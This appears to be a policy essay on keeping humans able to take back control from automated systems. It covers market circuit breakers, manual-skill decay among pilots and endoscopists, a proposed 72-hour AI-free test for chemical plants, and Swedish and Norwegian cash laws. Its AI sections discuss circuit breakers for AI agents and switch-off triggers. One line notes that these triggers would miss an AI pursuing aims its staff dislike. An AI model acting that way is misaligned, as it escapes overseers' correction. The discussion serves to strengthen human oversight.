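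The evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues find support for the magnet effect in their own data. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of shares that had hit their individual price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold when the market index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide threshold. But the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back just before the halts of March 2020, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that China's limits on single shares calm trading.

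The MWCB Working Group also rejects the magnet effect, for weaker reasons. It argues that 7 per cent can't have been a special level because the index kept falling after each halt. But the theory is about how fast a market reaches the threshold, not whether it stops there. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a rush to sell. Only the halt on 18 March, which came after the market had slid for two hours, is much of a test.

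The design of the breaker may explain part of the disagreement. In New York in 1997 and in China in 2016, the threshold for closing the market for the day was only slightly beyond the threshold for the first halt, so anyone who still wanted to sell after that halt had good reason to hurry. In March 2020 the first halt came at a fall of 7 per cent, but the market would have closed for the day only at 20 per cent. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes another remedy, halting trading when volatility rather than price crosses a set value. In its model, this weakens the pull towards a halt.

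### Pausing only the programs

South Korea's "sidecar" rule suspends only program trading. On KOSPI, the country's main market, if futures on the largest shares move 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program-trading orders in that direction for five minutes (Lee 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). Individual investors can still place ordinary orders, so people account for more of the trading during those five minutes.

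South Korea's sidecar, which pauses some trading for five minutes, doesn't appear to help much. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports that the exchange had used it on KOSPI 49 times that year by 23 September, compared with 26 times in 2008, during the financial crisis. On two days in late July, share prices kept falling after the sidecar until the full circuit breaker stopped all trading. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts ten full halts by 6 November. Critics told Lee that orders pile up during the five minutes and flood in afterwards. One market official thought frequent use had weakened the safeguard, and traders can easily come to ignore a warning they get every few days.

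### Did halts make automated trading more acceptable?

Regulators did relax other limits on automated trading to some extent, as one would expect if halts reassured them. After share prices plunged on 13 October 1989, public anger at program trading led the NYSE to propose a new restriction, according to WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition*. The resulting "collar" applied to index arbitrage, in which programs profit from gaps between the prices of shares and of futures on them. On days when the market had moved by a set amount, these programs could trade only in ways that would not push it further.

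The NYSE also had a sidecar, which it asked to abolish in 1998. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange* (1999), the NYSE argued that the market-wide breakers, the collar and its policy on halting single shares together made the sidecar unnecessary. The SEC agreed, and also let the NYSE loosen the collar. In this case, a general power to pause did help justify removing a specific limit on programs.

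That was only one of several arguments, though. The NYSE also said that traders sent in few program orders while the sidecar was in force, and SEC staff had found that it made no discernible difference in October 1997. When the NYSE dropped the collar too, it didn't mention the breakers in its explanation in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). It considered the collar useless against volatility and thought it unfairly singled out one trading strategy.

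The flash crash produced a similar split. Politicians wanted to clamp down on algorithmic traders, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but the regulators' advisory committee thought an automatic five-second pause had worked well and urged high-frequency traders to show more responsibility. The pause's success may have made the milder response easier to defend. This evidence concerns regulators rather than investors. Exchanges list investor confidence as one purpose of halts, but that doesn't show whether halts improve it.

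### Pausing and steering

The five-second pause also shows that a halt can work without changing a trading program's instructions. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a CME safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The algorithm behind the original sale still had the same instructions, and it kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

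A halt enforces people's authority to stop the market and gives them time. *Critical Market Crashes* mentions the argument that brokers can use this time to call their clients and take new instructions. If a person chooses a client's trades, the halt is a chance to change them. But over the decades in which exchanges refined their halts, algorithms came to make more and more of the decisions about what to buy and sell, and a halt doesn't return those decisions to people.

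Halts don't give workers leverage either. Floor traders could once stop the market by walking out, but by 2020 it could run without them. On 18 March of that year, hours after the fourth halt, the NYSE announced that it would close its trading floor because of the virus. Trading continued electronically.

People steered the market that month by means other than the halts. The US central bank cut interest rates to nearly zero on a Sunday, when the exchanges were already closed, and announced emergency lending two days later. Similarly, after the flash crash, regulators took two years to approve new market-wide rules, and the market stayed open while they worked.

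### Circuit breakers for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, for instance by placing orders or changing files. A circuit breaker could, for example, stop an agent that spent too much money in an hour. This would be very useful against an agent that is doing damage quickly.

Suppose the housing office installs a similar halt, which stops its AI system whenever the system rejects twice the usual share of claims in a day. The head of the office now has a working way to pause the system. To change how it decides claims, she would also have to know which assessments should come out differently, get the system's instructions changed, and have someone who could check the results. Her remaining caseworkers cannot check them, so she can do little during the pause except wait for it to end.

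Much then depends on who decides when the system restarts, and on what terms. In the American market-wide scheme, the auctions begin automatically after a 15-minute halt, whether or not the cause of the fall has gone away. This suits a market, because buyers and sellers agree on a new price in the auction. An AI system that restarted on a timer, however, would resume under its old instructions.

The office could require a person's approval instead. The supplier understands the system best, but it may lose money while the system is stopped. Claimants have the most at stake but would probably have no say. The review of the March 2020 halts is not encouraging on this point. The exchanges and FINRA took advice from six financial firms, including Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Virtu, and recommended making the rules permanent without changes. These firms knew the market well, but the rules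 also governed them.

The length of the pause also matters. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that American futures exchanges can generally halt trading for as long as they choose. Someone who can keep a system stopped until its instructions change has bargaining power over what it does, but only for as long as people can do without the service. Investors can easily go 15 minutes without trading, but tenants who claim help with rent cannot go a month without the money unless caseworkers can decide their claims by hand.

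## Manual backup in cockpits, clinics and chemical plants

A manual fallback looks like the resilience measure most likely to preserve human influence. To work, it needs people who know the job, and they can use that knowledge for more than handling outages. Switching to another AI provider, by contrast, gives nobody any practice. Keeping people in practice is hard, though, while a machine does the job well. Airlines have struggled with this for decades, and hospitals are beginning to.

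### Why automation weakens its own backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the remaining tasks, which tend to be rare and difficult. Meanwhile, the operator gets out of practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but an unpractised one overshoots, makes the process swing back and forth, and then cannot tell whether a fault or her own corrections are causing the swings. When she takes over, something has probably gone wrong already, so she needs more skill than on an average day.

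The knowledge behind these skills fades too. People recall what they use often, and they understand a process only after working on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations to have. The six remaining caseworkers in the housing office belong to such a later generation.

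Watching the computer does little to keep an operator in practice. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour, and an operator who has to log readings can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. She also cannot check each of the computer's decisions if the company installed it because its judgement was better than hers.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not an option. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to intervene. The owners of these systems also see the least reason to pay for that training.

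### What airline pilots remember

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly all the time but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots flew with and without the autopilot, the navigation computer and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make.

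The pilots still handled the aircraft well. During arrivals without autopilot or flight director, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

Navigation was much worse. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. All 16 had once learned to navigate with the older equipment, but none still practised doing so.

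Casner and colleagues also turned off the cockpit's fault warnings without telling the pilots and made instruments fail. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them did so at least four times. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures.

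The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much skill each of them had lost. Pilots made more navigation errors if their minds wandered more often. Following along with the computer may preserve the skill, or inattentive people may just navigate badly. Still, the results match those of 1971, and they suggest how a fallback could look better than it is. The housing office's staff might remember how to fill in the paper forms long after they had forgotten how to spot contradictions in a tenant's documents, and a drill that tested only the forms would miss that loss.

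### Rules on flying by hand

Aviation regulators have encouraged hand-flying since then, but they require it mainly in training. *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding advice from the FAA, the American regulator, says pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for a whole flight. It encourages airlines to let them do so on passenger flights, including for entire departures and arrivals. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them, and the lack of an agreed figure shows how little anyone knows about how much practice pilots need. The binding rules make pilots rehearse set manoeuvres, including recovering from a stall, flying without a reliable airspeed reading and taking off with a failed engine. The FAA warns that many of these exercises are so familiar to pilots that they may not measure real skill.

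The European regulator is more cautious about pilots practising manual flying with passengers on board. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also non-binding, asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may fly by hand. It notes that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain altitude.

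Many pilots seem to get few chances to fly by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over twenty airlines, 30 per cent of which admitted to knowing little about how well their pilots do it. Comments in the survey mentioned airlines that discourage or forbid hand-flying on passenger flights, and pilots who avoid it because monitoring software might flag them for small deviations. The least experienced pilots get the least practice. The survey's director, Sunjoo Advani, described a senior instructor who switched off the automation in a modern airliner's controls and struggled to fly straight and level.

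The survey is small and the story about the instructor is one anecdote. But airlines like those in the comments have only a nominal fallback. Their pilots hold licences and their manuals contain a procedure, yet hardly anyone practises it. The monitoring software further discourages practice, since pilots who practise risk looking like bad pilots.

### Finding polyps without AI

The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and AI systems mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on,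 so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This is a steep decline for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They probably hadn't forgotten how to find polyps, since they still did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused when it is off. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation" because doctors with a reliable assistant search less closely for polyps and give more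 attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend scheduled periods with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

A change in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent. That smaller drop could be chance. If it is real, either the AI made doctors worse even while they were using it, or something else, such as different patients or busier clinics, lowered both figures. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for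 patients' age and sex, but they did not adjust for how busy the clinics were. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against blaming AI alone. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating.

A Norwegian trial has since tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they had AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

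| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear when doctors stop using AI altogether.

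Their results do not rule out a lasting loss of skill, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall seen in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

Other studies are reassuring but have similar limits. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in detection without AI over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI performed better afterwards, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one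 study, the Polish one.

If lapses of attention caused the Polish decline, a manual fallback in medicine is more reliable than the headline figure suggests, because doctors could recover soon after losing the AI. But nearly all the doctors in these studies had learned to find polyps before they used AI, so the results provide little evidence about a hospital or housing office whose staff have always worked with it.

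### Running a plant for 72 hours without AI

One AI safety proposal would require chemical plants to prove that their manual fallback works by showing that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits.

Chemical companies that use AI today have mostly added it to older controls. The AI recommends settings such as temperatures and flow rates, and it sorts alarms by urgency. Independent safety systems still shut the equipment down if pressure or temperature crosses a limit. Yokogawa and JSR went further and let an AI system control part of a plant by itself for 35 days, but the independent safety systems stayed in place, so a failure of the AI would be unlikely to cause an explosion. The risk is that staff could not keep the plant running without the AI.

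The proposal begins with triggers for taking control away from the AI. Some concern the AI itself, such as corrupted sensor data or settings that start to swing back and forth. Others concern the plant, such as a confirmed leak or a pressure close to the shutdown limit. The last is an operator's judgement that the AI's advice conflicts with what she can observe. Any of these would immediately limit the AI to giving advice or switch it off.

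The operator at the control desk could switch the AI off without waiting for an AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long it stays off and whether to shut the plant down. Security staff would investigate the fault but could not veto urgent safety decisions.

The plant would also set a target time for staff to reach safe manual control, such as 30 minutes, and measure how long they take in drills. It would track the error rate without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill. After a failure, engineers would find the cause and check the data and models before turning the AI back on. At first the AI would only give advice while people ran the plant, and managers would compare its recommendations with what the staff did.

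A hypothetical exercise illustrates what a drill might reveal. A distillation column has run with AI for three years when the AI begins to recommend aggressive settings and the security team notices suspicious activity. The operators switch the AI off and expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes. It takes much longer, because newer staff don't know the normal manual settings and the AI no longer sorts the alarms. One junior operator has seen the column run without AI only in training slides. No study has yet measured such a loss of skill across the petrochemical industry.

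A 72-hour test is much harder than the three-hour outage of September 2026, but it still measures only the ability to get through an interruption. A plant could pass by having its few remaining experts work extra shifts, which they could not keep up for a month. The triggers are similarly limited because nearly all of them respond to faults. An AI that runs the plant well, but for purposes its staff have come to dislike, would set off none of them.

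### How often to drill

A small model shows how the interval between drills determines the skill available in an emergency. Its numbers are assumptions, because the 1971 experiment established that some skills fade within four months but not the shape of the decline. Let full skill be 1, and suppose that an unpractised person loses half of her skill every h months. After T months without practice, the share that remains is

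d = 2^(−T/h)

Suppose also that each drill closes a fraction r of the gap between her current skill and full skill. After many drills, her skill settles into a cycle. If L is its lowest point, just before a drill, then the drill raises it to L + r(1 − L), and the next interval reduces it to L again:

L = d[L + r(1 − L)], so L = dr / [1 − d(1 − r)]

The table uses h = 12 months. The average columns apply to an emergency on a random day.

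| Months between drills | Full recovery (r = 1): lowest | Average | Half recovery (r = 0.5): lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 97% | 89% | 92% |
| 3 | 84% | 92% | 73% | 79% |
| 6 | 71% | 85% | 55% | 65% |
| 12 | 50% | 72% | 33% | 48% |
| 24 | 25% | 54% | 14% | 31% |

If safe manual control takes 70 per cent of full skill, a plant has to drill every six months if each drill restores full skill, and every three months if each drill restores only half of what was lost. If Bainbridge is right that emergencies demand more than ordinary skill, and the requirement is 85 per cent, even quarterly drills that restore full skill are not quite enough.

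How well a drill restores skill therefore matters as much as how often it is held. Someone who joined after the AI arrived, and learned the job only through six-monthly drills with half recovery, would never get above 77 per cent. The pilots who practised odd instrument readings gained nothing, which suggests that r may be close to zero for unfamiliar faults. Alternatives that stay in everyday use, such as cash, avoid much of this problem.

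### When AI is much better than people

As Bainbridge pointed out, companies install automation because it does the job better. The better it gets, the more performance they lose by switching it off, even for practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a hospital that examined 100 patients with the AI off would miss adenomas in about eight patients that it would have found with the AI on. In the Norwegian trial, where AI made no measurable difference to experienced doctors, the same practice would have done patients no measurable harm. As AI improves, hospitals will find it harder to justify practising without it.

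In some airspace, pilots are already not allowed to practise flying by hand, however skilled they are, because EASA tells them to use the autopilot where procedures require its precision.

A large gap in performance also weakens the fallback as a source of leverage. The head of the housing office can threaten her supplier with a return to manual work only if the supplier believes she would do it. If manual work meant months of delays and many more mistakes, she probably wouldn't, even with forty practised caseworkers who could do the work.

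This objection is strong, but how strong depends on what the AI does better. Suppose caseworkers get 5 claims in 100 wrong and the AI gets 1 in 100 wrong. Over a winter with 5,000 claims, manual work would produce 200 extra mistakes. If the AI became ten times more accurate, there would still be only 245 extra mistakes, because the gap can never exceed the caseworkers' own error rate. The gap in speed and volume has no such limit, and if the office started using AI to reassess every tenant every week, forty people could not do the work at all. An office that wants a usable fallback therefore has to decide in advance what reduced service its staff could provide, and avoid promising tenants things that only the AI can deliver.

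A fallback that nobody uses for years may still matter, because people can take back control of a function only if someone still knows how to perform it. If the office keeps two practised caseworkers, and each practised caseworker can train two others in six months, it would have 6 caseworkers after six months, 18 after a year and 54 after eighteen months. That is optimistic, since new caseworkers rarely make good teachers right away. If nobody were left to teach, the office would have to relearn the job from old files while its tenants waited. A few practised people therefore help keep the loss of influence reversible, although they cannot make anyone decide to reverse it.

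### Running a process and choosing its aims

Being able to run a process does not give someone a say in what it is for. However well a pilot flies by hand, the airline still chooses the destination. Under the 72-hour proposal, an operator could switch off the AI on her own authority, but she would still try to meet the same production targets. Caseworkers who went back to paper would apply the same rules to families in temporary housing.

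Skill can still make authority more useful. Caseworkers who regularly read the documents themselves would know which families the rules turned away and could work out an alternative for the head of the office.

Skill can also give workers some power. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. They had this choice because they could run the process by hand, but it gave them no more say in what the plant produced.

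People perhaps have their best opportunity to influence aims when the AI returns after a drill. In a chemical plant, managers can usually settle a disagreement between the operators' choices and the AI's advice by measuring the product, but no measurement can settle whether a family deserved help with its rent. When a caseworker grants a claim that the AI would have refused, the office can treat the difference as a mistake or as a reason to review the rule. If it always treats the difference as the caseworker's mistake, its drills will teach the staff to decide as the AI does.

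## Cash in Sweden and Norway

Cash is a fallback that people can also use on ordinary days. A shop that takes a little cash every day keeps its till, change and cashiers ready without holding drills. Sweden and Norway are among the countries that use the least cash, and both have recently passed laws to stop it from disappearing.

### How far cash use has fallen

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, regularly asks people how they paid for their latest purchase in a shop. According to its *Payments Report 2026* (2026), 40 per cent had paid in cash fifteen years earlier, 10 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in 2025. Cash use fell this low sooner in Norway. FF News' *Cash use in Norway falls to 4%, says report* gives the Norwegian central bank's figure of 4 per cent for autumn 2020, well below the share before the pandemic. Norges Bank's *Financial Infrastructure Report 2026* (2026) puts the share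 at around 3 per cent since then. In the euro area, cash is still the most common way to pay in shops.

Many more people use cash now and then. A quarter of Norwegians use it at least once a month, and only 23 per cent never do. But just over 90 per cent of the monthly users also have online banking, payment cards and the payment app Vipps, so few of them depend on cash.

### Why both governments want to keep it

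The Swedish government gives its reasons in the bill *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), which builds on an inquiry from December 2024. The inquiry cited cyberattacks on Swedish food chains' payment systems, which sometimes disrupted payments for days. It also cited Ukraine, where cash and electronic payments work side by side during a war. Between 5 and 10 per cent of Swedes need help with electronic payments or rely on cash, and that share has not shrunk, although forecasters expected it to.

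Norway's reasons are similar. "There is a large group of people who are not digital," the justice minister, Emilie Enger Mehl, said in Life in Norway's *Norway Strengthens Right to Pay in Cash*. *NOU 2024* (2024), a government committee's report, added privacy as a reason, since no one can see everything a person buys if some of their payments are anonymous. The committee's mandate, *Mandat utvalg som skal se på trygge betalinger for alle* (2023), also noted that some people simply prefer cash.

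The Swedish inquiry argued that cash will work in a crisis only if it works in normal times. With 5 per cent of purchases made in cash, a complete failure of electronic payments would require roughly twenty times as many cash payments, and the inquiry thought that preparing for this would very probably cost more than it was worth. The Riksbank recommends that households keep SEK 1,000 per adult at home, enough for about a week's essential purchases. It also encourages people to pay in cash regularly to keep the system running. This relies heavily on goodwill, because one person's cash payments make almost no difference to whether a cash machine stays open.

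### How a little-used alternative decays

According to the bill, the decline in cash use reinforces itself. When fewer customers pay in cash, each cash payment costs the shop more, so the shop has less reason to accept it. Demand for cash services also falls, so banks and other companies cut them, which makes cash harder to use.

As fewer customers pay in cash, accepting it can quickly stop being worthwhile for a shop. The cost per cash payment is the fixed monthly cost of collecting takings, buying change and counting money, divided by the number of cash payments. In an invented example, a shop with 10,000 payments a month and a fixed cost of SEK 4,000 would spend SEK 1 per cash payment if 40 per cent of payments were in cash, and SEK 8 if 5 per cent were.

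If the shop stops taking cash, it loses only the customers who would rather go elsewhere than pay another way. Let q be their share of the cash payers and m the profit on a sale. Leaving card fees aside, accepting cash is worthwhile as long as

sNqm > F

Suppose refusing cash would save a shop SEK 4,000 a month, one cash payer in ten would leave, and each sale earns SEK 40 in profit. The shop would break even if 10 per cent of its sales were in cash. At 40 per cent, it would lose SEK 16,000 a month in profit from lost sales, and at 5 per cent it would lose SEK 2,000. Once the shop stops accepting cash, its customers have less reason to carry it, which lowers the share of sales paid in cash at neighbouring shops.

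Surveys show both halves of this loop. A third of the small Swedish businesses that the Riksbank questioned in 2025 refuse cash, and about half of those stopped accepting it in the past five years. Their most common reason is the risk of robbery, followed by the time spent handling cash and the difficulty of depositing it. In an earlier survey, people who had cut down on cash said that few businesses accepted it and that digital payment was easy.

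The services that support cash in Sweden have shrunk further. The number of counters where businesses can deposit their takings fell by about 85 per cent between 2017 and 2024, and none of the six largest banks now provides its required cash services at its own branches. Loomis is practically the only company that collects takings and supplies change. Deposit machines are a poor substitute, since they don't take coins and accept only about SEK 500 to 1,000 a day. Only 32 places in the country let people pay a bill over the counter without being a customer of a particular bank, 95 per cent fewer than in 2017.

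AI may speed up the decline of cash. The Riksbank describes AI agents that can buy things for a user within limits agreed in advance. An agent cannot hand over banknotes, so people cannot use cash for the shopping they delegate to agents.

### What the laws require

Consumers in Norway had a right to pay in cash long before 2024, but the parliamentary committee report *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Endringer i finansavtaleloven mv* says this right looked more extensive than it was, and some businesses ignored it. Since 1 October 2024, consumers have had a clearer right to pay in cash for purchases of up to NOK 20,000 at premises where a trader regularly sells goods or services, according to *Norwegian law backs cash for resilience and inclusivity*, from the pro-cash campaign site Cash Matters. The government's consultation paper *Høringsnotat forslag til endring av utmålingsforskriften*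 explains that the authorities can fine traders who break the rule negligently or on purpose. The limit may fall, and Norges Bank would accept NOK 10,000 or 15,000 but thinks 5,000 would be too low.

Sweden's law, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), took effect on 1 July 2026 and is much weaker. It requires food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills to accept cash for purchases up to an index-linked limit, which would have been SEK 5,730 in 2024. They may refuse if they cannot keep the premises safe, or if the cost of handling cash would force them to close. No authority checks whether they comply or can fine them, and customers gain no enforceable right. The Council on Legislation, which examines draft laws, called the law unnecessary and ineffective. Miljöpartiet, the Swedish Green Party, wanted supervision and penalties, and pointed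 out that the government had included both in the rules for banks.

The government replied that nearly all food shops and pharmacies already take cash, so maintaining this costs little, while restoring it later would cost more. That supports legislating early, but it is a poor reason to leave out enforcement, because the law will matter most when shops start to find cash a burden. The duty also does not apply in food shops that have only self-checkouts, so a shop can avoid it by removing its staffed checkouts.

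Parliament passed the bill. It also asked the government to investigate whether some public services should have to take cash too, according to *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*.

### When the right outlives the service

Since 2021, Sweden's six largest banks have had to ensure that no more than 0.3 per cent of the population lives over 25 kilometres by road from a place to withdraw cash. The inquiry found that services then shrank towards this minimum, because banks provided what the law required rather than what people needed.

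The banks can meet the minimum target for cash withdrawals even when many machines are out of service, as they did in the summer of 2025. Bankomat, a company owned by the banks, had decided to transport its own cash instead of relying on Loomis, to make supply more secure in the long run. Between May and September, up to 30 per cent of its machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few working machines. The banks still met the target, largely because the official count includes ICA supermarkets, where only customers of two banks can withdraw money, and only if the shop has enough in the till. The postal and telecoms regulator has calculated that the banks could remove 838 cash machines from the three largest cities and still comply.

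Norwegian law requires banks to provide cash in line with customers' needs, including when electronic payments fail. Many banks rely on a service at about 1,450 grocery shops, where customers withdraw cash through the card terminal. Norges Bank warns that this service stops working when the terminals lose their connection and switch to their offline backup. Customers can still pay by card, but a large part of the cash supply becomes unavailable when they might want it.

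Sweden has also extended offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel, to cover disruptions of up to seven days. The Riksbank and the payments industry agreed to make the changes by 1 July 2026, the day the cash law took effect. Offline cards may well serve most shoppers better than cash in a short outage. They also weaken the argument for keeping cash as an emergency backup, and they don't help people without a card.

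### The case against mandates

Shops and banks object to the cost. Before Norway's law passed, newsinenglish.no reported that the head of the hairdressing chain Cutters said he would "rather go to jail" than start taking cash. He argued that handling cash would raise prices and expose staff to robbery. The Swedish Bankers' Association says cash services have no viable business model and, like Loomis, wants the state to take responsibility for the basic infrastructure. The Swedish government says doing nothing would cost society more than the new duties will cost the banks. But it admits that part of the banks' cost is hard to estimate, so this comparison is largely a judgement.

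Crime is a more serious objection. Swedish police estimate that people carry billions of kronor in cash out of the country each year, often to launder it. But that problem mainly involves large sums. The Riksbank wants to cap cash purchases in shops at SEK 10,000, which would deal with part of the problem and still allow most everyday shopping.

Sweden's financial regulator doubts that cash is the best way to help people who struggle with digital payments, and would rather make digital services easier to use. It is probably right about many of them, but easier apps don't help during a power cut, or when a bank has closed someone's account. Low demand is the weakest objection to protecting cash by law, because a fallback that most people needed every day would not need legal protection.

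### Does cash give people leverage?

An option to leave gives customers leverage if a company believes enough of them would take it. If card companies raised their fees by one percentage point, a shop would pay SEK 2 more on a purchase of SEK 200. The shop in the calculation above, where a cash payment costs SEK 8 to handle, would still gain nothing by steering one more customer towards cash. If half its customers switched and the fixed cost stayed the same, each cash payment would cost about SEK 0.80 to handle, and the shop's threat to move customers to cash would become credible. Cash therefore gives shops bargaining power over card companies only if many people are ready to switch together, and 5 per cent of purchases is a small base.

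Cash gives people even less power over banks. They get their banknotes from machines that the banks own, and shops deposit the notes back into bank accounts. Cash in circulation was just under 0.9 per cent of Swedish GDP in 2023, so people could withdraw only a small part of the money in their accounts as banknotes. An unhappy customer can put more pressure on her bank by moving to another one, which doesn't require cash.

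Cash gives people some protection against the state. It hides some purchases from officials and companies, and it lets a person without a bank account buy food, though she would still find it hard to receive a salary or pay rent. Her bargaining power hardly changes, because holding banknotes does not make the state need anything more from her.

People who wanted to keep cash had more success through voting than through their own purchases. In a 2024 survey for Bankomat, 83 per cent of Swedes wanted cash to remain available, although most of them paid by card. Their card payments were slowly pushing cash out of use, and parliament stepped in to preserve it. A population that had also lost its political influence could not have counted on parliament to do so.

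### A human route in daily use

A comparable rule for the housing office would let any tenant choose to have a caseworker decide her claim instead of the AI system. If the office decided 10,000 claims a year and 5 per cent of tenants chose a caseworker, two caseworkers would each decide about one claim per working day. This would keep them in practice, and they could train others if the office wanted to withdraw the AI.

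The office would soon face the same calculation as the shopkeeper. Two salaries for 500 claims would look extravagant, and cutting one post would lengthen the queue and push more tenants towards the AI. Sweden's experience suggests defining the right by its result, such as a decision from a caseworker within four weeks, and having an outside body test whether the office delivers it. A rule that only required a human route to exist could be met with a poor substitute, as when a supermarket is counted as a cash machine. If the rule applied only in offices with caseworkers, it would lapse when the last one retired, just as the Swedish duty lapses when a shop loses its last cashier.

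The comparison fails because refusing the AI can do more harm than paying in cash. A customer who pays in cash gets the same bread, usually at the same price, and loses a few seconds. A tenant who refuses the AI might wait weeks longer and face a higher risk of a mistake, and a firm that refuses it might lose its customers to rivals. Governments can make shops and banks bear the cost of cash, but they cannot easily compensate a tenant for a late or wrong decision. Far fewer than 5 per cent might choose a caseworker, and many of those might already have been turned down by the AI, so caseworkers would rarely see an ordinary claim.

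The office could send a random 5 per cent of all claims to caseworkers rather than rely on tenants' choices. This would give caseworkers a steady supply of ordinary work, but it would also impose the slower route on tenants who had not asked for it.

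## Levees and building on floodplains

A backup can change how much people rely on the thing it backs up, and the longest record of this comes from flood protection. A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. Flood protection tends to attract building and lower preparedness, which offsets some or all of the reduction in risk. This is called the levee effect.

### Gilbert White's warning

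In 1936 the United States passed a Flood Control Act, and over the next three decades army engineers built embankments and floodwalls to protect about 5 per cent of the country's land. The geographer Gilbert White thought this approach was incomplete. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), he argued that levees stop the smaller floods but encourage people to build behind them, so a flood high enough to overtop the levee does far more damage. After years without a flood, residents also feel safe and stop preparing.

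*Gilbert F. White, PhD*, a page from ASFPM, the American association of floodplain managers, quotes White as writing that "floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." He wanted towns to give rivers room and keep people out of their way. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which built the levees, now credits him with an enormous influence on how the country manages floodplains.

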